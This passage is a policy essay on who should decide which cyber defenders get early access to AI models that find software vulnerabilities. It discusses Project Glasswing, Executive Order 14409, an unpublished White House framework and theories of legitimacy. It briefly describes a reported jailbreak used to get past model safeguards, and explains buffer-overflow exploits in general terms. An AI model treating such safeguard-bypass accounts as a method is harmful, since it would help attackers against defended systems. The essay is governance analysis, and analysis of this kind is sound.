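# Who has the right to decide which defenders receive dual-use cyber capability

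## The early-access decision and three tests of legitimacy

Some AI models are now so good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to attack them that their makers release them first to selected organisations, which use the head start to repair their software before attackers get similar models. This capability is *dual-use* because it helps people both repair systems and break into them. *Defenders* are the people and organisations that protect computer systems they own, maintain or have permission to test. A *gatekeeper* decides which defenders receive the capability, and when. During 2026 AI companies took on this role, and the US government then claimed part of it.

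Companies compete for a place on the list. Membership of the US government's programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, although those outside the administration know very little about how to join. An organisation without a place defends its systems with weaker tools. Much of the harm falls on third parties, such as a bank's depositors or a hospital's patients, so they have an interest in what gives anyone the right to choose who gets access.

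### Flaws, exploits and patches

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 64-character name and then copy in whatever a visitor types without checking the length. A visitor who types 500 characters overwrites the adjacent memory, and by choosing the extra characters carefully can make the machine run the visitor's own instructions. That input is an *exploit*. A *patch* is a correction to the program, in this case a line or two that rejects any name longer than 64 characters. A vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about is a *zero-day*, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

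Fixing such a mistake and exploiting it begin with the same work. A defender has to find the missing check, build an input that triggers the fault to prove it is real, write the correction, and try the input again to confirm that it now fails. An attacker does only the first two steps. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's account of its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, attributes the model's strength at security to its general strength at understanding and changing complex software. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of zero-days.

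A developer therefore cannot simply remove the dangerous half. In June the US government cut off access to two later Anthropic models after learning of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it, which defenders do every day. As a party to the dispute, Anthropic had an interest in making the technique sound harmless, and it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Still, the example illustrates how a request that worries officials could be the same one a hospital's security staff would make.

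A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and once it is published, attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the mistake it fixes. Organisations that install patches slowly are then worse off than before. Early access gives defenders a *head start*, meaning the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' access to an equivalent one, but a defender can waste it by patching late.

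### The events of 2026

- **April.** Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners and over 40 other organisations.
- **By June.** OpenAI has verified tiers of its own for security researchers and companies, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.
- **2 June.** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary scheme for early government access and the joint choice of "trusted partners".
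- **12 June.** The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shuts both off for everyone.
- **26 June.** Commerce clears Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026).
- **30 June.** The government lifts the controls. Access returns the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- **4 August.** White House staff take invited companies through the finished framework, which they do not plan to publish, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
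- **13 October.** The framework is still unpublished, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, observes.

### The parts of the decision

The decision about who gets the model has at least seven parts, though people speak of it as one. An organisation that ends up without the model needs to know which parts went against it, because each calls for a different argument.

| Part | What someone has to settle | What a shut-out defender would have to contest |
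|---|---|---|
| Danger | Is the model's cyber capability strong enough to justify holding it back? | The test, or the threshold |
| Timing | How long does each group wait? | The length of the wait |
| Eligibility | Which kinds of organisation may have it? | The category |
| Genuineness | Is this applicant who it claims to be, and does it do the defensive work it describes? | The facts about itself |
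| Monitoring | Who watches how defenders use the model, and what records do they keep? | The reading of its own records |
| Revocation | Who can cut access off, and how quickly? | The grounds for the cut-off |
| Complaints | Who hears objections, and can they change the result? | The reviewer's independence |

The *release decision* covers the model's danger, its safeguards, the timing of access and who is eligible. *Vetting* means checking that defenders are genuine, which is mostly a matter of fact. Measuring what a model can do is a technical matter, but deciding how much danger is too much is not. Eligibility is a judgement about whose systems ought to be safe first, which testing cannot settle.

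In April, as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic made all of these choices. Trump's June order gave several of them to officials. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to determine which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and the two sides then choose those partners together. In her commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, Louise Marie Hurel asked whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or merely what could be negotiated, and nobody in government has publicly answered.

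According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework that followed covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, so there may be no gatekeeper for those once the developer has released them. During the review period, the government would keep covered models in high-security environments and log in detail who uses them. Various officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. That may bring in more expertise, but it leaves a refused applicant unsure whom to write to.

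The parts sometimes interact badly. The directive of 12 June applied to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and took effect at once. Anthropic explained when it restored access that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Without that vetting, a revocation aimed at some users cut off everyone's access to the models, including that of American hospitals and banks.

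Complaints have had the least attention. Under its closing provisions in the Federal Register, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. This language is standard in executive orders, but it means the order gives an organisation left off the list no *recourse*, that is, no way to learn the reason and have someone review it.

### Legitimacy, legality and belief

Legitimacy here means the right to decide. When a gatekeeper has it, those who lose out have a reason to accept a decision they would have made differently, and a better reason than fear of the consequences or hope of being chosen next time. People often confuse legitimacy with three other things.

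One test is legality. Anthropic obeyed the June directive and called it a legal directive. In the same statement, it held that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the directive did not meet that description. Whether or not the complaint was justified, it makes sense only if an order can be lawful and still fall short. The same is true of Anthropic's own decision. A company may generally choose its customers, so the April list was presumably lawful too, but that does not establish whether a company should decide which of the world's software gets protection first.

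Legitimacy is also different from making a good decision. A stranger who drew up a perfect list of defenders would have no right to impose it, and a body with every right to choose will sometimes choose badly. People need legitimacy precisely when they think a decision is mistaken, so it would be useless if every mistake destroyed it.

The sociological meaning of legitimacy causes more confusion. Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), still a starting point for much of organisation studies, defined it as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of its society. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what an audience believes, so organisations can win, keep and repair it, partly through good public relations. Two reactions to the secret August framework show the difference. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White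 House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that the secrecy may not inspire public confidence, which is a prediction about what people will believe. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology at all, an objection that would stand even if every poll showed that the public was content.

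### Input, output and throughput

Most later writing about where a right to decide comes from builds on *Governing in Europe* (1999) by Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist. Scharpf was asking how the European Union could justify decisions that bound the citizens of many countries. He separated two sources of democratic legitimacy, a contrast he took from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. With *input legitimacy*, a decision binds the people affected because it expresses their will, through elections, representation or consent. *Output legitimacy* comes from solving their common problems effectively.

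Scharpf recognized that input legitimacy is more demanding than output legitimacy. Majority voting gives the outvoted a reason to comply only if they trust the majority not to sacrifice them. Scharpf thought such trust rests on a shared identity, and that Europe had too little of it. Output legitimacy requires only common interests that are broad and lasting enough to justify standing arrangements for dealing with them. Protection against hacking seems to be such an interest, since nearly everyone depends on the same few operating systems and software libraries.

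Scharpf's output legitimacy requires an arrangement that can be relied on to serve the public, with checks that keep those in power from serving themselves, such as courts, independent experts or the next election. Good results alone are not enough, because making a good decision is different from having the right to decide. One excellent list of defenders is therefore weak evidence of output legitimacy. A gatekeeper would need a record of good decisions and some reason to think that record will last when the gatekeeper's own interests conflict with the public's.

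Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added a third source of legitimacy, the quality of the governing process between what citizens put in and what they get out. Political scientists had tended to treat that process as a black box. Schmidt called this source *throughput legitimacy*, which is the same thing as *procedural legitimacy*. It depends on whether those in charge work competently, answer for what they do, let outsiders see it, and include stakeholders in their deliberations.

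Schmidt's most useful claim is that input and output legitimacy can partly make up for each other, but throughput legitimacy cannot make up for a lack of either. Voters tolerate mediocre results from a government they chose, and they tolerate a distant authority that delivers good results. Corruption, incompetence or exclusion in the process, however, can damage both input and output legitimacy. If Schmidt is right, a gatekeeper can lose its mandate by hiding its forms, even though publishing excellent ones would not earn it a mandate.

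The August framework does poorly by this standard. Critics at the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank in Washington, complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the names of the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the legal advocacy group's lawsuit, filed on 1 September, against four federal offices for the framework's text, the list of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. There is a good case for keeping the exact hacking tests secret, since anyone who knows them can train a model to fail them on purpose or learn what the NSA considers difficult. But the government could still publish the rules on which organisations may apply and what they must show, much as examination boards publish a syllabus while keeping the questions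 secret. Those rules reveal far less about hacking than the tests do, so the argument for hiding the tests does not extend to them.

### Standards without a world electorate

Scharpf and Schmidt had in mind a union with a parliament and a defined set of citizens. Early access to a model affects users of the same software in every country, and no body represents them all. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane dealt with a similar problem in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), which concerns bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They thought the consent of states alone was too weak a foundation, because many governments do not represent their people and poor countries often have little choice but to agree. They also considered worldwide democracy unattainable for the time being. They looked for a standard higher than mutual advantage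 and lower than full justice.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard keeps a role for the continuing consent of democratic states and adds three conditions on the institution's conduct. *Minimal moral acceptability* requires that the institution not persistently violate the least controversial human rights. *Comparative benefit* requires that it provide something people could not otherwise have. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching would not be too burdensome. *Institutional integrity* fails when the institution seriously and persistently departs from the procedures or goals it professes. Outsiders can seldom check any of this without help, so Buchanan and Keohane also required the institution to release reliable information about itself and to let people dispute how it is held accountable to them.

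They wrote about public bodies that make rules, but their idea of ruling is broad and includes attaching benefits to compliance. A company that gives a powerful tool to customers who accept its conditions is at least close to ruling in this sense.

### A hospital network refused access

Suppose Northfield, a network of nine hospitals with a security staff of four, asks for early access to a model. It wants to examine the appointment software its own staff wrote and the purchased systems that hold its patient records and run its infusion pumps. It receives a one-line refusal.

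Suppose the developer is the gatekeeper. It can supervise only so many users, and it has given the places to the firms that make the records system and the pumps. When the pump maker fixes a flaw, the patch goes to 900 hospitals, including Northfield's nine, while a place for Northfield would have protected only those nine. On those numbers the refusal looks sound, and if the developer chooses this way consistently and has some outside check on its own commercial interest, it has a good claim to output legitimacy. That claim is incomplete because no vendor will repair the appointment software, which no vendor wrote, and Northfield may be slow to install the patches vendors send. A developer that cared about output would have to weigh those gaps too. The developer has no input legitimacy, because neither Northfield nor its patients had a say, even through a representative, in making it the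 judge. It also fails on procedure, because its refusal was a single line with no criteria, no reason and no one to appeal to.

Suppose an agency of Northfield's own elected government, instead of the developer, makes the decision under a statute. The patients had a vote, and the legislature they elected can amend the statute or summon the officials, so the agency has a respectable claim to input legitimacy. But if the officials keep the eligibility rules secret and prefer defence contractors and the largest banks, which already have hundreds of security staff, nobody can examine how they decide and the weakest systems stay exposed. In Schmidt's terms, the secrecy also weakens the mandate, because voters cannot hold officials to account for a rule they have never seen.

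An independent panel would treat Northfield best as an applicant. It publishes its criteria and explains that it refused Northfield for not naming anyone responsible for the login credentials. Northfield appoints someone, appeals to different reviewers and wins, but the process takes five months, and attackers obtain an equivalent model in the third. The procedure was fair throughout, but the result was poor, and nobody had authorised the panel to decide. The length of a fair procedure depends partly on staffing, so the poor result would be easier to fix than the panel's lack of a mandate.

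Northfield might also be in a different country from its gatekeeper. It would then have no say through voting, and Buchanan and Keohane's tests would apply. A single refusal does not breach minimal moral acceptability, although a policy of refusing hospitals that serve a particular ethnic group would. Comparative benefit depends on which alternatives are feasible, such as a larger list, general release, or a gatekeeper with a better record. Integrity is the most useful test for a hospital, because the hospital can hold gatekeepers to what they have said. Trump's order told the Department of Homeland Security to ease access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, for "operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals". If the trusted partners were mostly large technology firms year after year, that would count heavily against the scheme, especially for American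 hospitals. Outsiders cannot yet check for such a pattern. The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September over the group's lawsuit, then declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

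## The case for letting AI developers decide

The argument for letting an AI developer decide is that it can protect more people, sooner, than any other gatekeeper, even though a developer that turned Northfield away would have no mandate from the hospitals' patients, and the one in the example gave no reasons.

### What a developer can do

A developer is the first to know what its model can do, because it tests the model before anyone else has it. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, many partners had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks. A public body would have had to hear about the model, get access, test it and agree on a list of recipients before the first partner could start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which implies a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months from April. A public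 body that took two months to organise itself would have used up between a seventh and a quarter of that time.

The developer also keeps possession of the model, since partners only send requests to a server and get answers back. The developer can log the requests, notice when users turn from their own code to somebody else's, and cut them off. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company limited access further in August. Customers of its scanning tool could have Mythos 5 examine code they owned and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without dealing with the model directly.

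This control is weaker when customers reach a model through another company's platform. OpenAI acknowledges in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may then know less about who the user is and what the request is for. Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic may have had the same difficulty.

Finally, a company can serve defenders in many countries at once, while a national agency answers to one country's voters. Glasswing's June entrants came from more than 15 countries. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by the same month the company had access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. But a developer can serve foreign defenders only as long as its home government allows it, as Anthropic's foreign customers found out on 12 June.

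### Raz's test of authority

Good results do not by themselves give anyone a right to decide. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an account of how they can support one. According to his *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would do better by treating A's directives as binding than by relying on B's own judgement. Raz measured "better" by the reasons B already has. For example, a patient who wants to recover will probably do so sooner by following a doctor's instructions about a dose than by improvising.

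Northfield has reason both to protect its patients and to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, who attack hospitals. If the decision were its own, it would probably approve itself, because it knows how the model would help its wards but not how its login security compares with other applicants' or what a thief could do with a stolen account. Most applicants would reason the same way, and a few of the several thousand would have their credentials stolen. A developer that sees all the applications and knows the model can rank the applicants better than they can rank themselves. Northfield therefore has reason to wait for access and not to borrow a partner's login, even if it thinks the refusal was a mistake.

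This is the strongest philosophical argument for the developer because it does not depend on Northfield's consent. Raz also set limits on it. An authority's directives have to rest on reasons that apply to the people who follow them, so a developer that ranked applicants by how much they might spend would lose its claim to authority. Authority also varies with the person and the subject. Raz's example was an expert pharmacologist, who may not be bound by the government's judgement about drug safety even though everyone else is. Similarly, Anthropic knows more than a hospital about what Mythos can do, but less about which of the hospital's machines would kill someone if they stopped.

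Raz added two conditions in a later essay, *The Problem of Authority* (2006). The first is that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. This is plainly true of whether a model can write working exploits. It is less plainly true of whether a small country's tax office should get access before a large bank, because people may reasonably want their own say in that. The second is that people must be able to find out that an authority meets the test, since they cannot sensibly defer to someone they have no good grounds to trust. A developer that relies on this argument therefore needs good results that outsiders can confirm.

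### How Anthropic chose

Anthropic named 11 outside partners in April. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three supply chips or network equipment (Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), and two sell security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others were Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, for about 50 partners in all. On 2 June, it announced about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many were in industries mostly missing from the April group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model.

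Anthropic explained that a successful attack on any of the partners' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This reasoning is sensible, and it is the same reasoning that put the pump maker ahead of Northfield.

The rule leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgment, though, including what counts as a catastrophe. An attack that shut down every public service in Estonia would affect about 1.4 million people, while a flaw in a popular video program might affect 100 million mildly. The June notice included neither the names of the 150 organisations nor the estimates behind the 100 million figure, so an organisation that missed out could not check how close it had come to qualifying. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber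 tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of those.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Palo Alto Networks published a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

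Anthropic has not published how many of the 10,000 the partners fixed, either in the May update or in the June notice. The partners would know, but most companies repair their own products quietly. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because what Microsoft or Cisco patches in its own code never reaches Anthropic's public list. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.

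Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in other people's open-source projects. On 2 November it showed the following.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by that review | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
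| Sent to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Over 4,000 more findings had passed review but had not been reported, although some duplicated known bugs or described problems that maintainers would be unlikely to fix. Anthropic blames the backlog on a shortage of people. A security firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a fix, which takes two weeks on average for a serious bug. By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to slow down. The dashboard does not track whether users have installed the patches.

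By May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws and knew that 75 (14%) had been patched. It expected many more patches as the customary 90-day window for fixes ran out. The share patched by November, which covers flaws of all severities, is no higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because maintainers received many of the reports only that autumn, but it gives no sign that patching is catching up with discovery.

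Patrick Garrity's reading in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. Garrity, a researcher at the company, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the models' findings grew by nearly 12,000. Garrity compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which overstates the failure, because nobody had yet checked most of those findings or told a maintainer about them. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be true, but a flaw that defenders fix in time also never turns up in an attack, so the low number is just as consistent with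 a successful head start.

The quality of the reports is in dispute too. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity. VulnCheck traces the curl reports to a newer Anthropic scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers. That would explain much of the difference from the outside firms' results, but it would also mean that Anthropic eased its own bottleneck by moving work to volunteers.

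When it launched a new defence programme in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

OpenAI's figures look far better than Anthropic's, but the two records do not show which company chose its defenders better. In April, OpenAI said that Codex Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, had contributed to fixing over 3,000 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. By late June, it reported that people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and that software had judged over 500,000 fixed, without giving their severity. These users were mostly repairing code they controlled, whereas Anthropic's dashboard tracks other people's code. The records do suggest that flaws get fixed fastest when the person who finds them can also change the code.

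### What wider or narrower access would have done

Good results support letting developers decide only if another way of choosing defenders would have done worse. If Anthropic had stopped at its April list, the power, water and healthcare suppliers that joined in June would not have received the capability. This would have made little difference to open-source maintainers, who already had more reports than they could handle.

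If Anthropic had instead admitted 5,000 organisations in April, those with their own engineers could have scanned and repaired their own products. Anthropic has some evidence for this. In the three weeks after it launched Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to firms fixing their own code. But the 5,000 organisations would also have scanned many of the same open-source libraries and sent the same volunteers thousands of duplicate reports, and each extra organisation would have given attackers another place to steal a login.

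On this evidence, Anthropic's stated rule should also have considered whether each applicant could fix the flaws it found. The size of a possible disaster is a good reason to want software repaired, but access does little if nobody has time to repair it. A gatekeeper that cared about results might therefore spend more on maintainers than on new partners. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by donating $4 million to open-source security groups in April and adding a $35 million fund of credits in August.

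All of this is guesswork, because no outsider has the data to run the comparison. Anthropic has the usage logs, each partner has its own repair records, and the victims know about the break-ins. An independent researcher with access to the partners could learn a good deal by comparing how many serious flaws the April and June groups each fixed in the eight weeks between their admissions. The result would be rough, because the two groups came from different industries. Comparing the lowest-ranked applicants admitted with the highest-ranked refused would be better, but Anthropic would have to hand over its rankings, if it made any.

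In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic withholds the details and simply says "trust us". He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the partners' head start was worth less than Anthropic believed. Others who had tested it disagreed, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. The complaint about details is harder to answer. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and for the findings it has reported or plans to report, it publishes coded fingerprints that people can later use to check the details. But that reason doesn't justify withholding the number of flaws its partners have fixed or its reasons for choosing them.

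### The objection from accountability

The developer chooses the defenders, decides what to count and reports its own results. No agreed criteria bind it, and no outside body can overrule it. A company might still choose well, but those who lose out have no way to establish that it did, and Raz's argument requires them to have one.

Even a modest rule with better criteria would soon require political judgments. Suppose Anthropic promised access to "credible defenders" first. An American company might take that to mean the firms that run services Americans depend on, while a citizen of a smaller country might take it to mean the national cybersecurity agency. If that country's government has just cancelled an election, the agency could use the model to protect hospitals or to break into the opposition's phones. Anthropic would then have to decide whether the government is democratic enough,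 or refuse everyone there and leave the hospitals exposed. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should identify and prevent such harms, but the principles do not give them standing to judge between a government and its opponents.

Supporters of the April decision have a strong argument that somebody had to act and no public body was ready. Executive Order 14409 came eight weeks after Glasswing began, and officials did not finish the framework until August. If Anthropic had waited, the likely alternatives were to release the model to everyone, which would have armed attackers as well as defenders, or to no one, which would have wasted defenders' head start. Anthropic had also discussed the model with US officials beforehand, so it did not act without the government's knowledge.

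This justifies acting in April, but it is a weaker reason for the developer to keep choosing alone, or for having no better arrangement ready by then. Anthropic wrote in June that it had been warning about the trend behind Mythos "for some time", so it could have asked others to help draw up criteria before it needed them. Once a suitable body can take over, the developer should hand it the decision and explain the choices made so far.

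Anthropic accepted part of this from the start, suggesting in its April announcement that an independent third-party body might be the ideal home for the work in the medium term. By August it was adding Glasswing partners in collaboration with the US government. In October it moved the existing partners into the top tier of its own programme, in which security teams apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers of access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

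## The case for letting governments decide

The argument for letting governments choose which defenders receive the capability is that the people who bear the risk of a bad choice can vote out a government but not a company.

### What an elected government can claim

Choosing whose systems should be safe first means weighing some people's interests against others', and reasonable people will rank a rural hospital, a bank and a water utility differently. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argued in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that when people disagree about justice, a democratic decision treats them publicly as equals, because everyone has an equal say. Anyone who overrides the result puts their own judgement above other people's. If Christiano is right, Northfield's patients have reason to accept their elected government's ranking even if Anthropic's would have been somewhat better.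 His argument holds even if the government makes a fair number of mistakes, whereas Raz's argument for the developer fails if the developer chooses badly.

An elected government has practical advantages too. It is already responsible for national security, so if attackers shut down a region's hospitals, voters will ask why officials did not prevent it. An applicant that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, but a government can impose one rule on every developer in its territory, demand their records and prosecute applicants who lie. It could also use police and intelligence files to expose a front company, although the NSA, which holds some of the best American files, also breaks into foreign networks.

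Finally, courts can restrain a government. A judge can require a public agency to show which law it acted under, whereas a company can usually turn a customer away without explanation.

### Developers who want governments to have the power

Some support for this view comes from the companies whose power it would limit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that followed the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced models to aircraft. He proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders of every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

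By late November Amodei was asking for more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

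A company that asks for limits on itself is usually more believable than one that asks for freedom, but rules that slow everyone may suit the leader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed how to regulate the industry. Karpf took this as a reason to keep the decision away from Amodei, and it also supports letting governments decide.

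Amodei's proposals would let a government decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, but none of the five principles addresses which hospitals or banks should get it early. Developers have strongly supported letting officials judge a model's danger, but have given very little support for letting them decide who is eligible for early access.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump's order of 2 June gives officials a part in both decisions. These are its most important clauses, from the Federal Register.

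| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | The NSA director decides which models count as "covered", using a classified test and after consulting other officials | The threshold, and whether a developer can dispute the result |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered | What happens if they never ask |
| 3(b)(ii) | The government can have up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners, on agreed terms for secrecy, security and use | What happens if officials dislike what they find |
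| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government "collaborate" to select the partners | The criteria, and who wins if the two sides disagree |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model | What officials may do under other laws |
| 5(c) | Nobody gains a right they can enforce against the government | Any recourse for a refused applicant |

The stated aims in choosing partners are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. These aims would favour a water utility over an advertising company, but they do not help decide between two utilities.

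Section 3(c) prevents officials from reading a licensing power into section 3, but it does not limit powers that Congress has given them elsewhere. Section 5(a) expressly preserves those powers. An official could therefore comply with the order and still use another law to stop a release.

Another part of the order addresses the problem Anthropic had with volunteer maintainers. Section 2(d) requires the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for flaws, check them and decide which patches come first. If it worked, it could keep 50 companies from sending the same bug to the same volunteer. But the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The briefing also raises concerns that large developers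 might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract hackers.

### From the June letter to the unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, but they intervened long before it was ready. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations on 9 June, according to the German broadcaster DW. On 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals, which led to the shutdown for every customer. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It had reviewed a demonstration of the suspected jailbreak, which turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

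The letter imposed an export control. Such controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. The letter could therefore apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of its kind.

The next intervention came before a launch. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. The government had never asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. OpenAI complied the next day, and about 20 companies got access.

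Accounts of who chose the 20 partners differ slightly. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says instead that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and it did not reach the company's most serious cyber-risk level. OpenAI conceded that tests cannot anticipate every use, and gave this as a reason for releasing the model in stages.

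That same day Commerce let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, which Anthropic had sold as the safer version, stayed unavailable until the end of the month. Restoring the more dangerous model first may have been reasonable, since only vetted organisations could use it, but the government did not have to explain the decision to the firms that had lost Fable 5.

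On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Nine days later CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that officials were now dictating which organisations could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, according to which partners in Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

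Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but have not published it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Staff asked companies to submit models as close as possible to release, and developers with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the scheme, according to Axios. By early September, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was demanding publication, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The large companies had read the rules, but most open-source developers had not.

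Then, on 29 September, the administration shifted back towards the companies. Six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu's Axios article, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord is hard to reconcile with the argument that the government should choose the defenders because companies should not police themselves.

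### An election is not a statute

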